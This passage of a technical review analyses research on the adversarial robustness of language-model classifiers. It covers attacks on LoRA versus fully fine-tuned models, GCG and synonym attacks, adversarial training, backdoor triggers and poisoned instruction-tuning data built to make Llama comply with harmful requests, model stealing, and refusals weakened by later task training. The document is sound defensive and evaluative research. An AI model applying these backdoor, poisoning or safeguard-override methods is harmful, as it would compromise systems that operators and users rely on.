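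A linear transformer with $L$ layers can carry out $L$ steps of gradient descent, starting from the memorised boundary. Li and colleagues derive the best step size for prompts with $n$ clean demonstrations, which is roughly proportional to $1/(nL)$. More layers and longer training prompts therefore both lead to smaller steps. If the attacker adds few enough demonstrations (up to roughly $n/d^{3/2}$, where $d$ is the input dimension), the model stays close to its memorised answer. Above that number, under further conditions that include $n$ being at least of order $Nd$, its error rate satisfies:

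$$\text{error} \le c_1 - c_2\left(1 - \tilde{\Theta}\!\left(\frac{Nd}{nL}\right)\right)^{L}$$

$\tilde{\Theta}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors, while $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive and don't depend on $N$, $n$ or $L$. The bound rises with the number of hijacking demonstrations and falls with depth and with the length of the training prompts. (The paper's explanation of the bound reverses the direction of the last term, but its conclusions are correct.)

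Adding layers has a limited effect. If we ignore the hidden factors and set $Nd/n = 0.5$, the term raised to the power $L$ is 0.50 with one layer, 0.59 with four and 0.60 with eight, and it cannot exceed 0.61. Doubling $n$ raises it to 0.75 with a single layer. Training on longer prompts may therefore protect a model more than adding layers.

In experiments with linear transformers, accuracy fell towards 50% as the number of hijacking demonstrations increased, and deeper models stayed more accurate. The GPT-2 results are similar, but the three versions differ in width as well as depth, so the effect of depth can't be isolated.

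Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from depth in models with two to 16 layers. The two results are compatible because the attacks differ. A model that takes small steps from a good memorised answer can resist weak, correct demonstrations. In the regression tasks, the hidden weights average zero, so the model has no useful memorised answer. The attacker can also offset smaller steps by making the demonstration more extreme.

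Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, use another measure of size, the dimension $m$ of each attention head. They derive a guarantee for linear transformers in which the tolerable change in the distribution of tasks grows with $\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling $m$ doubles it. But the adversary in their theory changes which tasks the model faces and leaves the demonstrations consistent with those tasks, so the guarantee does not cover an attack that falsifies one demonstration.

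### From numbers to text

With labels limited to +1 and −1, one altered demonstration has much less power. If four equally relevant demonstrations all have the label +1, the one-step formula outputs 1. Flipping one label lowers the output to 0.5, which is still positive, and making it negative takes three flips. A single flip is enough only if the query resembles that demonstration far more than the others. For example, if that demonstration's score is 5 and the other three each score 1, the flip changes the output from 2 to −0.5.

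Softmax further limits the attacker by turning the sum into a weighted average of the labels. A demonstration can then dominate only if it receives most of the attention. Random label errors may do even less harm. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) trained transformers on classification prompts in which each label had a 30% chance of being wrong, and they were about as accurate as standard methods. The targeted label swaps on Llama-2-7B did far more damage.

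It is also doubtful that large language models use gradient descent in this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the supporting experiments train models on prompts full of demonstrations, while language models learn from ordinary text. Under the one-step formula, the order of the demonstrations should not matter, but when Shen and colleagues reordered eight demonstrations for LLaMA-7B, its output probabilities changed. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only a limited part of ICL.

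The theory still explains how a model can be accurate on clean prompts but have no protection against a bad demonstration, since one gradient step has both properties. However, it can't predict how many reviews an attacker would have to mislabel to fool a particular language model.

### One demonstration and one training example

Fine-tuning also averages over examples. For a training set of $N$ examples with losses $\mathcal{J}_i$, Shen and colleagues write one full step of gradient descent as:

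$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \mathcal{J}_i(\theta_0)$$

In parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), the same update applies only to the small set of trained weights $\Phi$.

One bad example could control this process as well. Fitting a line through the origin to the four points in the worked example, with the altered label of −26, again gives a prediction of −5. With 20,000 training examples instead of four, the label would have to be −139,998 to give the same prediction. The important differences are therefore the number of examples and the limits on their labels. A film review can only be labelled positive or negative, so one mislabelled review among 20,000 should have very little influence, while one among eight demonstrations may have a lot. This argument comes from the update rule, not from measurements. Real training makes many passes over the data, and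 an attacker may be able to poison many examples at once.

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding demonstrations to a simplified transformer block has exactly the same effect on its output as adding a rank-1 matrix to one of its weight matrices. This resembles a rank-1 LoRA update, except that the matrix depends on the query and the model never stores it, whereas LoRA's $BA$ is the same for every input and remains after training. An attacker who alters a demonstration can tailor it to one known query, but its influence ends when the operator removes it from the prompt. A poisoned training example has to work on queries that the attacker hasn't seen, and deleting it from the dataset after training doesn't undo its effect on $\Phi$.

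## Parameter-efficient fine-tuning: attacking the model after training

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a model for a task, so researchers attack the classifier after training. Most of them use LoRA, and the natural comparison is with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. Of two studies that make this comparison, one found that LoRA left the attack success rate (ASR) unchanged, and the other found that it made models less robust. The differences are mostly small in both, and the model family and the strength of the attack affect robustness much more.

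### Training first, attack second

The experimenter trains the small set of weights $\Phi$ on task data, keeps the version that does best on validation data and freezes it. The attack then searches for an altered input as it would against a zero-shot classifier, except that the loss comes from the trained model:

$$x_i^{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{x' \in \mathcal{C}(x_i)} \mathcal{L}\big(I, x', y_i;\, \theta_0 + \Delta(\Phi)\big)$$

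After training on 20,000 labelled reviews, a model has learned what the labels mean and almost always answers with one of them. This removes two problems that complicate the scores of prompted models.

But the training run adds choices of its own: the data, the rank, the learning rate, the random seed and the point at which to stop. A fair score for the method is therefore an average over $S$ runs with different seeds, each with its own robust accuracy $R$:

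$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R\big(\theta_0 + \Delta(\Phi_s)\big)$$

Many published scores come from a single run, or don't say how many runs they cover.

### A synonym attack guided by gradients

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* tested 13 models from three families: Google's T5, which has separate parts for reading and writing text, and Meta's OPT and Llama, which have a single part for both, as GPT models do. The models ranged from 60 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each one on five datasets and attacked it using its own gradients, so this is an adaptive, white-box test. The attack has four steps:

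1. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the model. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the attack averages their gradients.
2. It picks an influential word and looks for replacements with DeepFool, originally an attack on image classifiers. It discards any candidate whose cosine similarity to the original word is too low.
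3. It tries each remaining candidate and measures how far the text's vector moves along the gradient. If $e$ is the vector of the current text, $e_j$ the vector with candidate $j$, and $v$ the gradient, it chooses

$$m = \arg\max_j \frac{|(e_j - e) \cdot v|}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

4. It makes the substitution and starts again, for a set number of rounds.

As written, the absolute value in step 3 would allow a substitution that moves the text against the gradient and so lowers the loss. The researchers expected the loss to rise with each round, so their code may differ from the formula.

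The ASR here is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack turned wrong. Each cell gives the range across model sizes.

| Dataset | Task | T5 | OPT | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews, 2 labels | 64–95% | 15–23% | 13–14% |
| SST-2 | Film-review sentences, 2 labels | 73–94% | 10–19% | 15–16% |
| MRPC | Paraphrases, 2 labels | 78–96% | 12–25% | 11–12% |
| AG News | News topics, 4 labels | 15–58% | 18–28% | 18–22% |
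| DBpedia | Encyclopedia categories, 14 labels | 11–60% | 20–29% | 23–27% |

The researchers concluded that single-part models like OPT and Llama are more robust than T5. This fits the three two-way tasks but not the other two, where the largest T5 resisted the attack better than every OPT and Llama model. (On AG News its reported ASR is 15.3%, but its accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 84.7%, which implies about 8%.)

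On IMDB, the attack also replaced 7 to 14% of the words for T5 models but only 3 to 7% for OPT models. A classifier that changes its prediction only after more substitutions is harder to fool, though the researchers interpret T5's higher rate as a further sign of weakness. If the attack found fewer acceptable replacements for OPT, or stopped sooner, part of OPT's low ASR is due to a weaker attack.

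Larger T5 and OPT models were usually more robust, with exceptions. On SST-2, OPT's ASR fell to 10% at 6.7 billion parameters and then rose to 19% at 13 billion.

Some of the altered texts are poor. In one review, "messed up 2 orders" became "eventhough up 2 orders". (The paper presents this as an IMDB film review, but it's about a restaurant.) In a paraphrase example, "install a new culvert" became "mount a nouvelle drains" in the first sentence and "install a newer septic" in the second. The two sentences no longer clearly mean the same thing, so a model may be right to change its answer.

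### With and without LoRA

To test whether LoRA affects robustness, the researchers trained three of the models on IMDB with and without it.

| Model | ASR without LoRA | ASR with LoRA | Words replaced without LoRA | Words replaced with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 770M | 83.5% | 83.1% | 10.4% | 11.4% |
| OPT, 1.3B | 18.5% | 18.6% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| OPT, 2.7B | 16.5% | 16.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

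The ASR changed by less than 0.4 points in every case. The researchers say that LoRA didn't affect the replacement rate either, but that rate rose by 10% and 15% for two models and fell by 12% for the third. Since the changes go in both directions, they may only be normal variation between runs.

The LoRA results in this comparison match those for the same models in the main IMDB table to four decimal places because, as the appendix explains, LoRA was the standard set-up throughout. The main results for T5, OPT and Llama are therefore all LoRA results, which makes them more useful as evidence about PEFT. This also means that the claim about LoRA itself rests on three extra training runs on one dataset, with no repeated seeds and no model above 2.7 billion parameters.

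The attack also failed more than 80% of the time against both OPT models. A stronger attack might have revealed a difference between the LoRA and non-LoRA versions.

Storing the weights at 16, 8 or 4 bits changed the attack success rate by less than two points. Adding a classification head, an output layer that scores only the allowed labels, raised the rate from 23.0% to 31.5% for the smallest OPT model and from 19.2% to 27.4% for the next smallest. For models with 1.3 billion parameters or more, the head changed the rate by less than 1.5 points.

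The researchers suggest that DeepFool can find the best direction more easily through a small output layer. If so, the higher ASR reflects this attack more than the classifiers, and TextFooler might not produce it. In any case, comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned one that has a classification head changes the output format as well as the learning regime.

They also compared T5 with Flan-T5, its instruction-tuned version, after fine-tuning both on IMDB. Flan-T5 had the higher ASR at three of the four sizes up to 3 billion parameters. They suggest that its earlier training on similar datasets made the influential words easier to find. The result at 11 billion parameters is unclear because one table gives an ASR of 66.0% for Flan-T5 and 47.5% for T5, but the main results list the 66.0% model as T5. If the main results are right, Flan-T5 was probably more robust at that size.

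### LoRA against full fine-tuning on AdvGLUE

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Within or Beyond?*, reached the opposite conclusion about LoRA. They fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on the ordinary GLUE tasks, then tested them on AdvGLUE, the static set made to fool fine-tuned BERT-style models. Besides LoRA and prefix tuning, they tried AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training; IA3, which trains vectors that rescale the model's activations; and BitFit, which trains only the bias terms. The table gives accuracy averaged over six subsets.

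| Method | RoBERTa-base, clean | RoBERTa-base, AdvGLUE | RoBERTa-large, clean | RoBERTa-large, AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7% | 36.6% | 91.4% | 55.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 90.0% | 30.9% | 92.5% | 54.0% |
| AdaLoRA | 89.7% | 30.1% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| Prefix tuning | 86.9% | 34.7% | 91.4% | 55.3% |
| IA3 | 86.0% | 31.8% | 89.7% | 50.4% |
| BitFit | 86.8% | 28.2% | 90.8% | 52.0% |

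Full fine-tuning has the highest AdvGLUE average for both models. LoRA is 5.7 points behind on RoBERTa-base and 1.5 points behind on RoBERTa-large, even though it is more accurate on clean inputs.

The subsets seem to be very small. Each LoRA score equals a whole number of correct answers out of 148, 78, 121, 162, 148 or 81 questions, and these add up to 738, the size of AdvGLUE's public development set. With accuracies $p_k$ and $q_k$ for the two methods on subset $k$, which has $n_k$ questions, the standard error of the difference between their averages is roughly:

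$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \frac{p_k(1-p_k) + q_k(1-q_k)}{n_k}}$$

This gives about 2.7 points for RoBERTa-large and 2.5 for RoBERTa-base. The true values are probably somewhat smaller, because the formula treats the two methods' answers as independent, but both were tested on the same questions. The gap of 1.5 points could easily be chance, while the gap of 5.7 is a little over two standard errors and harder to attribute to chance.

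Both gaps depend heavily on RTE, the second-smallest subset. On RoBERTa-large, the fully fine-tuned model answered seven more of the 81 RTE questions correctly, which accounts for almost all of the 1.5-point gap. The two methods are tied on average on the other five subsets. On RoBERTa-base, leaving out RTE halves the gap to 2.9 points.

The scores may also not be comparable. Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation for each score and say they averaged over five seeds. An average of five runs should correspond to a whole number of questions only about one time in five, but all 12 LoRA scores do, compared with two of the 12 for full fine-tuning. The LoRA scores may therefore come from single runs, which would make them noisier.

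Another problem is that a worse classifier can do just as well on AdvGLUE. When Liu and colleagues trained only the top layer of RoBERTa-base, it scored 76.8% on clean inputs and 36.4% on AdvGLUE. Full fine-tuning scored 12 points higher on clean inputs but almost the same on AdvGLUE. The benchmark's questions were selected because they fool accurate fine-tuned models, so a model that has learned the task less well can gain from being closer to random guessing.

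The same may have happened with RTE. On RoBERTa-base, LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning on the clean examples (86.6% vs. 78.7%) but much lower on the adversarial ones (22.2% vs. 41.8%). Attacking each model separately would test whether LoRA was more fragile or had only learned the same mistakes as the models used to build AdvGLUE.

### Questions with misleading text

The second test used Adversarial SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions with misleading text added to the passages. Some additions are grammatical sentences that resemble the question, and others are strings of unrelated words. Each of its five parts has about 1,000 to 10,000 questions, so chance affects the results much less than with AdvGLUE. The table gives the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

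| Model | Method | Clean | Adversarial | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | Full fine-tuning | 82.3% | 70.1% | 12.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | LoRA, rank 8 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 11.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | Full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 74.9% | 10.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | LoRA, rank 8 | 82.3% | 71.1% | 11.2 |
| OPT-13B | Full fine-tuning | 74.1% | 62.4% | 11.7 |
| OPT-13B | LoRA, rank 8 | 75.3% | 61.5% | 13.8 |

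Full fine-tuning again has the higher adversarial score in every comparison. With RoBERTa, though, it also scored higher before the attack, and the two methods lost about the same amount. OPT-13B is the best evidence for a real difference, because LoRA scored 1.2 points higher than full fine-tuning before the attack and 0.9 points lower after it. But that comparison used only 1,000 training examples.

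Raising LoRA's rank from 8 to 32 quadrupled its trainable weights but changed the adversarial scores by less than two points, in no consistent direction. This suggests that LoRA's fragility does not come from having too few trainable weights.

Liu and colleagues recommend full fine-tuning wherever resources allow. Their results somewhat support this advice for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible under attack. However, full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large took more than twice as much memory as LoRA (15.25 GB versus 6.95 GB).

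### A theorem about weights

Liu and colleagues also argue mathematically that PEFT must be more sensitive to disturbances than full fine-tuning. They start from the fact that PEFT can reach only some of the models that full fine-tuning can. This is true of LoRA, because adding $BA$ to a weight matrix produces another matrix of the same shape. But the larger set contains fragile models as well as robust ones, and training on ordinary data gives no particular reason to end up with a robust one.

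Their Theorem 4 adds a disturbance $\epsilon$ to the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and then lets the weights move to a new minimum. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, full fine-tuning moves them by:

$$\Delta\theta = -H^{-1}(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} + \epsilon)$$

PEFT can move only within its own smaller space, so it can't respond to the part of $\epsilon$ that lies outside. This is a model of what happens when the training data change and training continues. In an attack on a finished classifier, the weights stay where they are and the input changes. If $x$ is the text in vector form and $\delta$ the attacker's change, then for small changes:

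$$\mathcal{L}(x + \delta;\, \theta) - \mathcal{L}(x;\, \theta) \approx \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x;\, \theta)^\top \delta$$

The gradient with respect to $x$ appears nowhere in the theorem, so the theorem can't explain the results on AdvGLUE.

The proof also seems to be wrong. When the disturbance lies entirely outside the PEFT space, the extra loss that PEFT is supposed to suffer is:

$$\epsilon^\top \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^\top H^{-1} \epsilon$$

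The proof shows that this is positive for the $\epsilon$ that maximizes it, and concludes that it is always positive. But if $\epsilon$ points opposite to the gradient, both terms are negative and full fine-tuning suffers more.

Their argument from flatness has a similar gap. They cite research that links robustness to a flat loss, meaning one that changes little when the weights change. But they measured how widely the weight updates are spread, and LoRA's narrower spread shows only that it altered the weights less.

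### Model size and attack strength

Howe and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments on fine-tuned classifiers. They used Pythia, an openly documented model family, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained each classifier on 20,000 task examples for three passes. They describe ordinary fine-tuning and count the computation over all of a model's parameters, so they appear to have used full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. They did not test a LoRA model, so their experiments don't show whether the results also hold for PEFT.

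Larger models were not reliably more robust. On IMDB, ten rounds of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, attacks succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On a simple task of choosing the longer of two words, size made no difference. Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed. Earlier research on image classifiers, cited by Howe and colleagues, found that size and extra unlabelled data improved robustness, though not enough to solve the problem.

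The effect of the attacker's computation was much more regular. If $\rho$ is the ASR and $\kappa$ the computation spent on an attack, as a share of what it cost to pre-train the model, the results roughly follow:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a \log_{10}\kappa + b$$

When attacks rarely succeed, this means that $\rho$ is proportional to $\kappa^a$. With $a = 0.5$, for example, an attacker who doubles the computation succeeds about 1.4 times as often. Larger models usually had a lower $a$, so extra computation helped the attacker less.

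LoRA and full fine-tuning could have the same ASR under a weak attack but different values of $a$. The comparison on IMDB used only one attack strength, so it can't rule this out.

Howe and colleagues also attacked the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, which they prompted with harmful requests instead of fine-tuning for a task. Every increase in size made these models more robust. They attribute this to the Instruct models' safety training, which the classifiers lacked. That is plausible, but the task and the form of the answers also changed.

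Differences in initial refusal rates also don't explain why the larger models did better. The smallest Instruct model refused only 55.6% of the requests before any attack, while the largest refused 98.1%. Because the ASR covers only requests that the model had refused, it tends to favour weak models.

### An earlier stage of training

A classifier's robustness may also depend on what it learned before its final task. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, trained ten models to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. Each model learned its target task from 600 examples, either directly or after training on 12,000 examples from one of the other two tasks. Where training losses differed a lot between versions, they adjusted the length of training to bring the losses closer, so that one version wasn't better fitted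 than the other. They then attacked the models with TextFooler and A2T, a gradient-guided synonym attack.

The earlier stage raised the ASR in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and task. Judged only by clean accuracy, GPT-2 improved on gender bias, from 76.3% to 79.1%, but its ASR rose from 39.7% to 47.8% and its robust accuracy fell from 46.0% to 41.3%. (The paper's text reports this result for hate speech, but its table lists it under gender bias.) Many of the other changes were only a point or two, which could be due to chance with a test set of 1,000, but an increase in 25 of 30 combinations is a consistent pattern.

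Turbal and colleagues used LoRA only on the three largest models, GPT-2 XL, Gemma 2B and Phi-2. The ASR rose in 21 of 36 comparisons for these models and in 67 of 84 for the seven smaller ones, counting each attack and each earlier task separately. They suggest that LoRA may avoid some forgetting because it leaves the original weights frozen, but their design can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size.

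The closest thing to a direct comparison is between GPT-2 Large fine-tuned conventionally and GPT-2 XL fine-tuned with LoRA. When trained directly on the target task, GPT-2 XL had the higher ASR on all three tasks, by 1 to 10 points. But it is also twice as large as GPT-2 Large, so this difference can't be attributed to LoRA either.

### Adversarial training

In-context learning can only use attacked examples in the prompt, but fine-tuning can train the weights on them. Howe and colleagues did this in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples, up to 80% of them from the pool and the rest from the clean data. They made the attack stronger from round to round because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped working.

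On several tasks the ASR fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean inputs usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took more computation, so the total was higher.

Turbal and colleagues had weaker results when they made 10% of BERT's training data adversarial. They trained BERT on hate speech, political bias and gender bias in turn, and then attacked it on all three with A2T. The adversarial examples lowered the final ASR from 33.1% to 26.4% on gender bias and from 29.7% to 28.2% on political bias, but raised it from 21.6% to 25.3% on hate speech, the first task. Howe and colleagues used a much larger share of attacked examples, which may explain their stronger results, but the attacks and tasks also differed.

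Even the stronger version leaves the attacker with an advantage. For a given model size, Howe and colleagues compared the computation spent on adversarial training with the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. When the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could restore the 2% rate by less than doubling its own. This advantage shrank as models grew. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it, but the largest models tested had only about 12 billion parameters.

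Protection also depends on how closely the real attack resembles the one used in training. Training against GCG suffixes worked well against BEAST, a weaker attack that also appends a suffix. Training against random suffixes did much less to stop GCG, and helped small models more than large ones. When the attacker inserted the GCG tokens near the end of the text instead of after it, large Pythia models kept most of their protection on the spam task, while small ones gained it more slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker put the tokens at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

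## Poisoned training data and weakened refusals

The attacks on fine-tuned classifiers described so far begin after training. An attacker who can add examples to the training data may do damage that these tests don't detect. Fine-tuning can also make a chat model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even without an attacker. A classifier can have either problem and still have high robust accuracy.

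### Backdoors and flipped labels

A backdoor links a trigger, such as a rare word, to an answer of the attacker's choice. To plant one, the attacker adds the trigger $t$ to some of the training texts and gives them all the same label $y_t$. The trained classifier then works normally until the trigger appears. If $x_i \oplus t$ is a test input with the trigger added, the attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of inputs from other classes that the classifier now labels $y_t$:

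$$\text{backdoor ASR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_t \ \text{and}\ F(x_i \oplus t) = y_t]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_t]}$$

TextFooler is unlikely to find the trigger, because it only replaces words with synonyms. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) can insert any token, so it might find the trigger by luck. A film-review classifier with a backdoor could therefore have the same robust accuracy as one without.

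Untargeted poisoning is cruder. The attacker flips the labels of some training examples to make the classifier less accurate overall. An operator with a trustworthy test set can detect the damage as a drop in accuracy on clean inputs.

An attacker can poison the training set used for parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) or the demonstrations used for in-context learning (ICL). A zero-shot classifier has no task data to poison, but its base checkpoint may have been trained on poisoned data.

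### Why LoRA might resist one attack and not the other

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning under both kinds of poisoning. Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the model's output on another:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta F(x;\theta)^\top\, \nabla_\theta F(x';\theta)$$

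In an infinitely wide network, this kernel stays constant during training. Suppose that two such networks are identical except that one trains its last layer with LoRA and the other trains it fully. If $h(x)$ is the input to that layer and $A$ is the LoRA matrix that starts with random values, the kernels differ by:

$$K_{\text{LoRA}}(x,x') - K_{\text{full}}(x,x') = h(x)^\top (A^\top A - I)\, h(x')$$

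For a layer 1,024 units wide and a LoRA rank of 8, the usual starting values give $A^\top A$ eight eigenvalues of about 1/3 and 1,016 of zero. The identity matrix $I$, which represents full fine-tuning, has 1,024 eigenvalues of 1. LoRA therefore learns from each example in only eight directions, and more weakly in each than full fine-tuning does.

Liang and colleagues argue that this makes a backdoor harder to plant. The attacker wants the model to learn the trigger without disturbing what it learns about the task, which is easiest when the gradients for the trigger and the task are perpendicular. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, with the cosine of the angle between them typically about 0.03. In eight dimensions it is typically about 0.35, so the trigger and the task interfere more. Flipped labels do the most damage when their gradients lie along the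 same line as the clean ones, so training in few dimensions should make LoRA more vulnerable to them.

The argument about directions is informal. The theorem only shows that LoRA has a smaller kernel, so every example, clean or poisoned, changes the model less at a given learning rate. That can't explain why LoRA would resist one attack better and the other worse. The experiments also used a learning rate ten times higher for low-rank LoRA than for full fine-tuning, which would offset at least some of the difference.

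### Results against full fine-tuning

Liang and colleagues compared LoRA at rank 8 with full fine-tuning of BERT-large on six binary GLUE tasks, with five runs per setting. For the main backdoor test, they added a fixed trigger string to a share of the training texts and labelled all the altered texts 1. On inputs containing the trigger, LoRA was up to 30% better on SST-2 (film reviews) and QQP (duplicate questions), and about equal on a grammar task. Neither method lost accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

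The paper also tests four other backdoor attacks. The accuracies in the table are for inputs with the trigger. The paper doesn't report the attack success rate for these attacks, but the accuracies are consistent with testing on SST-2's 872 development sentences, 428 of them negative, so we can calculate how many negative sentences the models labelled positive.

| Backdoor | Accuracy, full fine-tuning | Accuracy, LoRA | Implied ASR, full fine-tuning | Implied ASR, LoRA |
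|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several words together as the trigger | 82.91% | 89.14% | 33% | 19% |
| Writing style as the trigger | 75.34% | 85.51% | 49% | 27% |
| Poisoned texts keep their correct labels | 91.78% | 92.39% | 12% | 11% |
| Trigger in the instruction | 51.37% | 53.13% | 99% | 95% |

The style attack gives the clearest evidence for LoRA, because its 10-point gap is large compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation below two points for both methods). The 6-point gap for the multi-word trigger is only about two standard errors, because full fine-tuning's accuracy varied a lot (82.91% ± 6.77 points). The attack with correct labels barely worked on either method, since LoRA models mislabel about 8% of negative sentences even without poisoning. The attack on the instruction worked almost every time on both.

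LoRA's advantage did not extend to untargeted poisoning. When Liang and colleagues flipped training labels at random, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with the share of flipped labels. The gap was small on SST-2 but clear on QQP and on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a passage answers a question.

On SST-2, flipped labels did much more damage when LoRA's rank was below 16, while higher ranks made backdoors more effective. This matches the theory, but high-rank LoRA used the same low learning rate as full fine-tuning, so the learning rate may explain part of the pattern. Contrary to another of the theory's predictions, the spread of $A$'s starting values made little difference to the damage from flipped labels, although it did affect backdoors.

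To protect against backdoors, Liang and colleagues recommend using the lowest rank that still performs well. This advice is reasonable for an operator who mainly fears backdoors, but poor for one whose labels come from careless or hostile annotators.

A final test poisoned 2% of the instruction-tuning data for Llama-3.2-3B, a generative model, to make it comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared. Three attacks succeeded 87 to 93% of the time after full fine-tuning and 85 to 89% after LoRA. All six rates correspond to whole numbers out of 99, so the two methods seem to differ by only two, four and six prompts across the attacks. These differences could easily be chance, and LoRA gave little protection in any case.

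### LoRA, soft prompts and ICL under three attacks

In *Last One Standing*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared LoRA, soft prompts and ICL by having GPT-2, GPT2-XL and LLaMA-7B classify news, encyclopedia entries, questions and film reviews. They gave ICL four demonstrations, then adjusted the training of the other two methods until accuracy was similar, which took 200 to 600 examples for LoRA and 200 to 1,000 for soft prompts.

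| Attack | ICL | LoRA | Soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Most vulnerable | Close to random guessing | Close to random guessing |
| Model stealing | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Backdoor | Close to random guessing | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

No method did best against all three attacks, which is also the paper's conclusion.

In **membership inference**, an attacker tries to determine whether a text was in the task data. The attacker checks how confidently the model gives the text's correct label, since models are usually more confident on examples they have been given. On encyclopedia entries with GPT2-XL, an attack that wrongly flagged 1% of texts outside the task data identified 52% of the ICL demonstrations, but only 1.0% of the LoRA training examples and 1.1% of the soft-prompt training examples. Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of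 data, because each of four demonstrations matters more than one of several hundred training examples. Consistent with this explanation, the attack became less effective when they used more demonstrations.

**Model stealing** means sending texts to the classifier and training a copy on its answers. With 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original more than 80% of the time on encyclopedia entries, whichever method the original used. Queries written by GPT-3.5 worked almost as well as real texts. The attacker had to know the base model but did not need the task data. The attacker could also use the copy to develop input attacks that transfer to the original.

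The backdoor trigger was a rare word at the start of the poisoned texts. For LoRA and soft prompts, the attack worked better as the share of poisoned examples rose from 10% to 75%. With ICL, it did no better than random guessing, even when three of the four demonstrations contained the trigger. Wen and colleagues left out film reviews because poisoning a two-class task greatly reduced ordinary accuracy under every method.

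Wen and colleagues found LoRA vulnerable but did not test full fine-tuning, so their result is compatible with LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning in the other study. Their ICL result is harder to reconcile with the label swaps that made Llama-2-7B wrong on most inputs. But those swaps were chosen to change the answer to one known input, while a backdoor has to teach the model a new rule from at most three examples. Model size may also matter. Small models largely ignored flipped labels in tests by Wei and colleagues, so a larger model might learn a trigger more easily.

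ICL's resistance is also limited to poisoned demonstrations. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Kandpal and colleagues in which the attacker fine-tuned a backdoor into the model beforehand, and the backdoor still worked when every demonstration was clean.

### Refusals after task training

Chat models learn to refuse some requests during post-training, and later training on an unrelated task can weaken this. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Llama-2, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming. The paper doesn't specify whether they used LoRA or updated every weight, so the results are evidence about task training in general. (The "low-rank" models in its subtitle are compressed models, which have nothing to do with LoRA.)

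A privacy test measures refusal most directly. The models received text from a public collection of company emails and had to supply an email address. The table shows how often the chat models declined.

| Model | Before tuning | After mathematics | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 77.1% | 33.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 58.1% | 36.0% | 46.1% |

One plausible reason is that every question in a mathematics dataset has an answer, so the training rewards only answering. The loss of refusals did little harm in this test, because the tuned chat models produced the complete correct address at most 0.3% of the time.

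The loss can also depend on the rest of the prompt. In another test, the private details appeared earlier in the conversation. When the demonstrations showed such details being withheld, the maths-tuned 7B chat model still refused 97.4% of requests. When they showed details being disclosed, it leaked 29.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% before tuning. The 13B chat model leaked about a third of the time both before and after tuning.

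The models in the paper had to label descriptions of immoral acts as "wrong" or "not wrong", with added instructions meant to override their safeguards. The share of immoral acts labelled "not wrong", which is not a refusal rate, rose from 10.2% to 91.8% for the maths-tuned 7B base model.

| Model | Before tuning | After mathematics | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.2% | 91.8% | 32.2% |
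| Llama-2-13B | 22.3% | 31.1% | 42.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 45.1% | 99.4% | 89.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 38.3% | 90.1% | 84.1% |

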